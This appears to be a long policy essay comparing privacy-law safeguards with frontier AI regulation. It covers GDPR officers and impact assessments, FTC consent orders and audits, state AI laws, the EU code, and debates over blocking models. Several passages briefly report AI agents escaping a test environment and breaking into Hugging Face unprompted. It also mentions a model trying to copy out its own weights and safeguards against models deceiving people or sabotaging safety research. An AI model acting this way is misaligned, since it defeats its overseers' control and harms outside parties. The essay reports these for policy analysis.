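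Secrecy also limits public scrutiny, which Arnold and Llerena argue is valuable, though they accept that some details are hazardous. After the Hugging Face break-in, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions, which they could do only because the basic facts were public. Most incidents can probably be described publicly without revealing how to repeat them.

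### A handful of companies

The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, has just over 1.2 million organisations on its public register and estimates that up to 2 million more should be on it. It cannot inspect them all, so it has to rely heavily on complaints, breach reports and organisations' own records. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. A regulator can check each of them, which partly makes up for its lack of statistics.

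The group of companies may grow. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of companies will rise more slowly, because one developer can release several models. The European chapter's drafters had the same concern about the EU's lower threshold, and urged the Commission to update it or use other tools to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

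### Lasting breaches and minor AI incidents

Some data breaches do permanent damage. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. These included security clearance forms, which list applicants' relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. A foreign intelligence service could use this material for decades to identify American agents or put pressure on officials, and the victims cannot change their fingerprints or relatives. The government offered them credit monitoring, which does not protect against espionage.

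The breach was not unusual in the number of records lost. The health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records the same year, and Edwards and colleagues found that both breaches fell within the range their model predicted. But the number of records is a poor measure of harm when some records matter to national security. A privacy regulator that relied on it would have missed the national security implications, which were the most important aspect of this breach.

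Many AI incidents are small and reversible. The Hugging Face break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, but it showed that models could escape a test environment and attack a real company without anyone telling them to. The main argument for making developers report near misses is that regulators can learn from such events without waiting for a disaster.

How much regulators can learn about large incidents from small ones depends on whether both have the same causes. Henderson and colleagues assume that they do in cybersecurity, where companies share so much software that one flaw can affect a few of them or thousands. The assumption is plausible for AI-run cyberattacks too, but much less so for biological weapons, because regulators can infer almost nothing from a count of minor chatbot failures about how often a model will give expert help to someone able and willing to use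 it. For that risk, they will have to rely mainly on tests of what the models can do.

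## Written programmes and named responsible people inside the company

Tests of dangerous capabilities protect people only if someone inside the company has to run them and act on the results. Privacy law tries to ensure follow-through by making organisations write down how they will protect data and put particular people in charge. The frontier AI laws also require a written plan, but the American ones let the company decide who is in charge of it.

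### The GDPR's records and its data protection officer

Suppose a hospital wants to launch an app for booking appointments. Article 24 of the GDPR requires safeguards, including, where proportionate, written policies on matters such as who may see the bookings. Article 30 requires a record of what the app does with personal data: why the hospital collects it, whose data it is, who receives it and whether it leaves the EU. Where possible, the record must also state when the hospital will delete the data and how it keeps the data secure. The data protection authority can ask for this record at any time. The record also helps the hospital keep track of the data it has to protect.

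Articles 37 to 39 also require public bodies, and organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises and trains staff, monitors whether the hospital follows the law and its own policies, and deals with the authority. The hospital must involve the officer early and provide enough resources. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

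The officer can hold another post unless it creates a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to monitor their own decisions.

A data protection officer cannot veto the app. The hospital's managers can overrule the officer's advice, and the hospital is responsible for the result. The officer's influence comes from expertise, access to senior management and direct contact with the regulator. In 2023, 25 European authorities surveyed organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions about their work, but the authorities also found officers who lacked resources or had no real access to top management. People answering a regulator's questions have reasons to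 give positive answers, so the problems are probably more common than the replies suggest.

### The 2019 Facebook order

American law has no general equivalent of the data protection officer, but the FTC can create something similar through a consent order. Facebook's first order, from 2012, required a comprehensive privacy programme with designated employees in charge. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had broken that order by misleading users about their control over their data. The 2019 settlement included a $5 billion penalty and moved responsibility much higher up the company.

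Under the new order, Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document the result. It had to appoint compliance officers to run the programme, and a new privacy committee of independent directors had to approve them. Only that committee could remove the officers, not the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. An independent nominating committee chose these directors, and removing one took a supermajority vote.

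Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers also had to certify separately to the FTC that the privacy programme complied with the order. Once a year they had to certify that the company complied with the order as a whole. Anyone who signed a false certification could face civil or criminal penalties. An executive who has to sign has a strong reason to ask subordinates for proof, and cannot easily claim later that nobody mentioned a problem. An outside assessor also checked the programme.

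Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect and what to do with it, as long as it documented its decisions. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with this order either, and proposed stricter terms. The company, now called Meta, disputed the allegations.

### Who is in charge of a frontier AI framework

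California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover in its framework, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, when it applies safeguards and how it uses outside evaluators. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The section does not require a responsible officer, a board committee or an executive's signature. Illinois will require much the same from 2028. New York requires more detailed frameworks than California, according to a comparison of the laws by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

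The EU's code of practice is more specific. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and a company that assigns them as follows, where appropriate for its risks, has presumptively met the commitment:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, own it and must manage it.
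- At least one other executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors them.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board or another independent body assurance that the whole process is adequate.

Signatories must give all these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. METR notes that signatories also commit to a healthy risk culture, for example by keeping risk staff independent and rewarding them for estimating risk correctly.

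| Arrangement | Who is named | Who protects them | Whom they report to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | A data protection officer, whose contact details go to the authority | The law bars instructions about the job and dismissal for doing it | The highest level of management |
| 2019 Facebook order | Compliance officers | Only the board's privacy committee can remove them | The chief executive; they also certify compliance to the FTC |
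| State AI laws | Nobody in particular | No protection attached to a post; whistleblower rules cover some staff | Whomever the developer chooses |
| EU code of practice | Holders of four responsibilities, including an executive outside research and product development | A commitment to independence and resources, but no rule on dismissal | Assurance goes to the board or another independent body |

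The code's monitoring executive is the closest AI equivalent of a data protection officer, but has weaker protection and probably faces more pressure. A hospital loses little by delaying its booking app, but an AI company that delays its best model may lose customers to a competitor within weeks. The person recommending that delay therefore needs more job security than a data protection officer.

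Few companies had created such a post voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described one in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company carries out its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post exists to make decisions or to challenge them.

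OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed evidence and made recommendations. The company's leaders could decide without it, although a board committee could reverse their decisions. These scores measure what companies published, and some companies may have had risk officers they did not mention.

### Whistleblower channels

The state laws do more for employees who report a danger than for those whose job is to look for one. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act.

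Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law requires the company to give the employee who complained monthly updates and its officers and directors quarterly reports, leaving out anyone the complaint implicates. This gives a junior researcher a route to the board that a manager cannot easily block. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in May 2026 Connecticut also passed whistleblower protections for people working on frontier models.

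Who counts as a covered employee is controversial. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Other employees still have some protection. METR points out that anyone working in California can report a suspected violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, to a government agency. But an engineer outside the risk team who sees a danger the framework never mentioned may have no violation to report, and so less protection.

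Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosures of any violation of the AI statute. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect employees who go to the press.

Whistleblowers cannot replace a data protection officer, who has a duty to look for problems and a right to be involved early. Whistleblowers report only what they happen to see, usually at some risk to their careers.

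### Following one promise: the security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. California and Illinois therefore require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or their own staff.

Suppose a developer's framework states that only approved employees can access the weights, and that copying them off the company's servers requires two people's approval. To keep this promise, the developer needs internal controls, such as a list of approved accounts and software that blocks any transfer without a second approval. The controls produce evidence, including access logs, approval records and the results of break-in attempts by hired testers.

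If an investigator then finds that dozens of former contractors can still open the files, the developer has failed to comply with its framework and could face a civil penalty, even if nobody has stolen anything. If it also told the public it was following the framework, it may have broken the ban on materially false statements, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law is most useful before a theft, because a penalty afterwards does not get the weights back.

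None of this works if the promise is vague, because an investigator could hardly prove that the company had broken it. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' security measures, Amazon did best, at 74%, with nearly three pages that named particular encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. xAI scored 0%, having written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

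The EU's code limits this problem by requiring signatories, at a minimum, to protect their models from non-state outside attackers and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. A minimum seems necessary because companies have not made weight security a priority voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments, in which weight security came last.

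California's law is weak on evidence. The GDPR's accountability rule makes missing records a violation in themselves, but California's framework section has no such rule, so the Attorney General may have to find the former contractors' accounts without the company's help. Developers can also redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, although they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Hiding security details from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the promises that matter most. Illinois's annual audits will partly fill this gap.

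### Waldman's case against privacy programmes

Ari Waldman, a law professor, argues that privacy programmes often produce paperwork instead of protecting privacy. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and studied product demonstrations, webinars and trade literature. He found that companies used policies, assessment forms and training records in place of actual limits on what they did with data.

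Waldman built on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on employment discrimination. Edelman found that employers responded to vague civil rights laws by adopting policies and grievance procedures, and that courts gradually came to treat these as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. Waldman thinks privacy law is going the same way, with companies defining compliance and regulators accepting their definition. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), which also draws on interviews with technology workers and internal company documents, he describes privacy staff with little influence over product design.

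Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. In the United States and Germany, they found influential officers who had access to senior management, and privacy staff spread through the business. American officers said the FTC's broad standard had helped them. Because the FTC could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without publishing a checklist, companies needed an expert to work out what customers would expect.

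Both accounts can be true. Bamberger and Mulligan asked the most respected officers about their own work, while Waldman also talked to the engineers who were supposed to act on it. A company can have an impressive privacy officer whom its engineers never meet. Neither project used a random sample, so their findings don't show how common either kind of company is, and neither measured harm to users.

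Bamberger and Mulligan's most useful point for AI is that a vague standard worked because the FTC decided what it meant case by case, and companies could not be sure that their own reading would satisfy it. The state AI laws leave much more of that interpretation to developers. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' own safety evaluations, even if useful in themselves, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards by making the industry the technical authority.

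Compliance that exists only on paper could also be harder to detect in AI safety than in data protection. A poor privacy programme often leads to breaches or complaints, but an AI safety framework that nobody follows may look just like a good one until there is a catastrophe.

### When the company writes its own standard

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken its framework came six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this category required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also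 work on its own for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability, but also that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on proxy tests. So the company had written the rule, interpreted it and chosen the test for whether it applied. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

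Under the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, a company is liable if consumers could reasonably read its claim in more than one way and one of those readings is false. A similar rule for frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. SB 53 does not include one, and it is unclear how a court would read an ambiguous promise.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond current law. Separating the documents is sensible legal drafting and may let companies publish goals they are not sure they can meet. But a company that breaks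 a promise made only in the voluntary document has probably not violated the framework the statute requires, although lying about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

A developer can also change the binding document. California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but does not forbid it to weaken a commitment. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. In 64% of cases where companies had published an account of the revision, readers could not have learned from it what had changed. The figure was 30% when any mention of the general type of commitment counted as disclosure. xAI published no account of its changes.

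Some of the changes removed the kind of detail an enforcer needs. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI-driven research as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed both the number and the dates. Anthropic's scaling policy had described planned security audits, which the company expected to include sample checks of whether controls worked and tests by expert hackers. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. The nearest equivalent Zhu found is in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. This promise is less specific than the old one, but it is now in the document that California can enforce.

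Zhu's figures are approximate. Language models did much of the coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and many of the documents were voluntary policies. A company may also weaken its text without weakening its practice. Still, the pattern is a problem for a law that relies on companies to write their own standards. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work and make it much harder to lower a standard unnoticed.

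The frameworks were not very demanding to begin with. Their median overall score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many of the gaps therefore reflect companies' choices more than immature science. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats how much detail California should demand as an open question.

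Some evidence suggests that companies act on safety thresholds even when it is expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could introduce stronger security controls. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is OpenAI's own account, and the announcement came weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause. Outsiders can seldom check such accounts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were few external assessments of whether companies followed their frameworks, partly because little information was public and no standard form of audit existed.

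## Risk assessments before use, and the power to stop a system

An impact assessment, unlike a written programme, covers a single planned activity and is done while the plan is still easy to change or drop. How much it protects people depends on who reads it and whether they can stop the plan.

### The GDPR's impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment when an activity is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Its examples include large-scale use of sensitive data, large-scale monitoring of public places, and automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people.

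A trial at a high school in Skellefteå, Sweden, shows what the assessment is for. In 2018 the school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for about three weeks. A proper assessment would have gone through these steps:

1. Describe the plan: what the cameras record, whose faces they capture, why, and how long the school keeps the data.
2. Test whether it is necessary. A teacher can also call a register.
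3. Identify the risks to the pupils, as opposed to the school. A pupil whose facial data leaks cannot get a new face.
4. Choose measures against those risks, such as encryption, early deletion and a real option to refuse.
5. Judge how much risk remains.

The controller must also take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and review the assessment when the risks change. It does not have to publish the result.

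If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The authority has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would break the GDPR, for instance because the controller has not reduced the risk enough, it must give written advice and can ban the processing. If it does not object, the controller can go ahead.

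In 2019, long after the trial had ended, the Swedish authority found that the school board's assessment was inadequate and that the board should have consulted the authority. It fined the board 200,000 kronor, or roughly €20,000.

Authorities publish few figures on prior consultation, but it appears to be rare. One likely reason is that controllers rate their own remaining risk. A controller that rates it "high" has to consult the regulator and may wait for months, but it can start at once if it rates the risk "medium".

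Informal pressure has sometimes worked better. In February 2020 the Irish authority learned that Facebook planned to launch its dating service in Europe ten days later. It complained that it had received no impact assessment and inspected the company's Dublin office. Facebook then postponed the launch, which went ahead that October. In June 2023 Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the same authority said it had not seen an assessment, and launched it a month later. The authority did not formally ban either product, but its power to do so probably made both companies more willing to wait.

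California's privacy agency has adopted a milder version. Since 1 January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy act have had to assess the risks before they start selling personal data, processing sensitive data or using software to make significant decisions about people. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities already under way on that date. The first filings, due by 1 April 2028, will contain summary information and an executive's attestation, though the agency can demand the full assessments. An earlier draft would have prohibited any activity whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits. The final rules describe prohibiting such activities as the "goal" of the assessment, so an unfavourable result does not automatically stop a project.

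### The AI versions

| Assessment | What triggers it | Who reads it | Can anyone say no? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR impact assessment | An activity likely to be high-risk | The controller; the authority if high risk remains or if it asks | Yes, the authority |
| California privacy risk assessment | Selling data, using sensitive data, automating significant decisions, and some other activities | The privacy agency gets a summary, and the full text on request | Not on the basis of the assessment alone |
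| Fundamental rights impact assessment | First use of certain high-risk AI systems by public bodies and some companies | The national market surveillance authority | Not in advance; the authority can act later |
| Model report under the EU code | Putting a model with systemic risk on the EU market | The AI Office | Not in advance; the AI Office can restrict or recall the model later |
| State transparency report | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | No |
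| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |

In the fundamental rights impact assessment, an organisation describes how it will use the AI system, whom the system could harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then notifies the authority of the results but need not wait for approval. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty, so no organisation has to do the assessment yet.

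The EU code's model report is the most demanding of the AI versions. It describes the model, its safeguards and any outside evaluation, and the company must justify its conclusion that the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but commits not to go ahead if the model fails them. The report does not need the AI Office's approval. The office can later order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but that is of little use once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

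In the American states, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can publish all this on the day of release, which leaves readers no time to object beforehand. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 amendment removed the ban.

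Reports triggered by a release also don't cover the period before it, when a company may already be using its most capable model with fewer safeguards. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. California addresses this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

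The word "any" could be a weakness. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report their risk assessments without setting a legal minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to follow those frameworks, but developers still mostly decide how thorough their assessments are.

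Arnold and Llerena also question whether a state agency is the right recipient for risk assessments. Information about dangerous unreleased models matters most to the federal government, which leads on national security, yet some state laws restrict what agencies may share from these assessments. They see an advantage in periodic reports, because a company that reports on a schedule has less reason to rush an assessment just before a launch.

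### Why a risk matrix can hide a catastrophe

Assessors often rate the likelihood and severity of each risk on a scale from one to five and multiply the two scores. Suppose a company uses this method to compare a data leak with a catastrophe (the numbers are invented):

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Matrix score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data leak | 20% | $50 for each of 100,000 people, or $5 million | $1 million | 4 × 3 = 12 |
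| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The catastrophe has 100 times the expected loss of the leak, but the matrix gives the leak more than twice the score. A company that addressed risks in order of score would deal with the leak first.

The scores are misleading because they are only ranks. The catastrophe would cost 200,000 times as much as the leak, but its severity score is just two points higher. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the rarest risks are also the most severe.

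The simplest solution is to assess any risk of mass death outside the matrix, however unlikely it seems. The frontier AI laws in force do this by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risk specifically.

Expected loss is a better guide, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 is very uncertain. With no past AI catastrophes to count, an assessor would have to infer the probability from tests of the model and guesses about who might misuse it. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion. If it were 1 in a million, the expected loss would be $1 million, the same as for the leak. An assessor who found these two probabilities equally plausible should use their average, which is about 1 in 2,000 and gives an expected loss of about $500 million. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher estimate, so being unsure of the probability is a poor reason to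 ignore the risk.

The assessor's reasoning could also be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an estimated probability is very small, the chance of an error in the argument behind it can matter more than the estimate. Suppose the company's analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the true risk is 1 in 100 if it is. That possibility contributes 1 in 10,000 to the overall risk, which nearly doubles the original figure.

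But anyone who can imagine a tiny chance of a trillion-dollar loss could abuse this arithmetic to justify stopping almost any project. A law that lets the government block a model therefore has to specify how much evidence the government needs.

### Blocking a model without an AI law

The states left out such a power partly on purpose. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, but acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable first step, but the law gives officials no way to act on an alarming report.

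The federal government has already stopped two models without an AI safety statute. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access by the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

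The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them. The government can act within hours, but the public could not tell what evidence it had for this order or what would have satisfied it.

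### Anthropic's draft bill

Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the state laws' threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing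 an assessment.

To block the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Hashim argues that it could make blocking a model harder than it is now.

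The word "imminent" may be the biggest obstacle. A test can show that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, but not that someone is about to use that help. The catastrophe in the scoring example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so it would almost certainly not qualify as imminent, despite an expected loss of $100 million.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft bill. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, that the harm thresholds came from California law, and that the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety and chemical risks.

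Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court. He also pointed out that under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

Mowshowitz has the better argument about the order of events. A developer whose model is wrongly offline for a week loses revenue, and perhaps customers, but nobody can reverse a mass casualty attack. Cimino's concern about abuse is also legitimate, as the unexplained June directive shows. A short suspension that expired unless a judge confirmed it would partly meet both concerns. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised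 clearer language on state powers, but only further dialogue on blocking.

### Amodei's speed limit and its critics

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down. He proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. The legislation would let the government block risky training.

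The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days, a gap that Parekh (2026) highlights in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. A compulsory wait has an advantage over the October draft because it gives evaluators time to examine a model before anyone has to prove it is dangerous. The GDPR's prior consultation also imposes a wait, but only on controllers that admit to a high remaining risk.

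*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics already suspected the company of trying to shape regulation to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The criticism has some merit, since a rich company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small one can. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and whether the rules would reduce the risk does not depend on its motives.

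Others distrust Anthropic for the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raised practical problems with proposals of this kind a few weeks before Amodei's second essay. A rule on self-improving AI has to define the term, and it is unclear whether using a coding agent to improve a training system would count. Someone must also decide when a model is safe enough for internal research, and Lorica doubts that the developer's own assessment is sufficient. He accepts short delays for safety testing but is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months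 of public use first, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

Some Democrats want developers to get permission before they begin. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license work on "advanced" AI. The department would decide what counts as advanced, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Licensing would put the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when harms are irreversible, but a department with such broad discretion could also block harmless research.

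Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a presidential veto and that the administration favours light regulation.

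## Independent audits

Regulators learn most of what they know about a company's risks from the company. An audit gives them a second source by having an outsider examine evidence that they lack the time or skill to check. The FTC has required outside assessments of companies' data practices for more than two decades. Its experience suggests that auditors find very little when the company decides what question they answer.

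### How the FTC's assessors worked

The FTC's settlements with Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 each required an outside professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The company chose and paid the assessor, with the FTC's approval. David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". A colleague predicted that a single audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

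Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, examined the published versions and called them "woefully inadequate". Both companies had used a procedure called attestation, in which managers describe the privacy programme in writing and choose the criteria for judging it, and the assessor looks for evidence that their statements are true. Google's managers made seven such statements, including that the company had a written privacy programme, specific employees working on it, and a process for assessing privacy risks. The evidence included a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue arose.

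Auditors can test a company's controls directly instead of relying on management's account of them. If a company says it requires strong passwords, an assessor who relies on management's account confirms that a written password policy exists, while an auditor who tests the control tries to set up an account with a weak password to see whether the system refuses. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* draws a related distinction between audits, which measure a company against criteria fixed in advance, and assessments, which measure it against a standard of its own making. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to proof that a company had cleared a high-jump bar it had designed itself.

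Gray also found that Google's 2012 assessment covered everything from email to self-driving cars in only 22 pages. Neither company's assessor appeared to have mapped where users' data went, which is usually the core of a privacy audit. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, but the public version of the assessment for that period did not mention the case. Much of what Gray found missing could have been in the redacted text. But she could read the seven statements, and they did not set a demanding standard, whatever the redacted text contained.

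Hoofnagle warned in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that many policymakers mistook these assessments for something as rigorous as a formal audit, which let the FTC and the companies present them as more effective than they were.

### PwC's report on Facebook

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's controls for the two years from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's privacy practices were cleared by PwC*. PwC's report, which 9to5Mac dates to April 2017, concluded that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

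By then Facebook had known for over a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data through an outside developer's app. The app also collected information about the friends of people who installed it. It reached 87 million users this way, according to EPIC (2018), the privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report. Most of the harvesting took place before the assessment period began, but Facebook discovered it and asked for the data to be deleted during that period.

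MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC as saying that its opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC had vouched for the programme that Facebook's managers described, and its opinion of that programme may have been correct. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, or had to.

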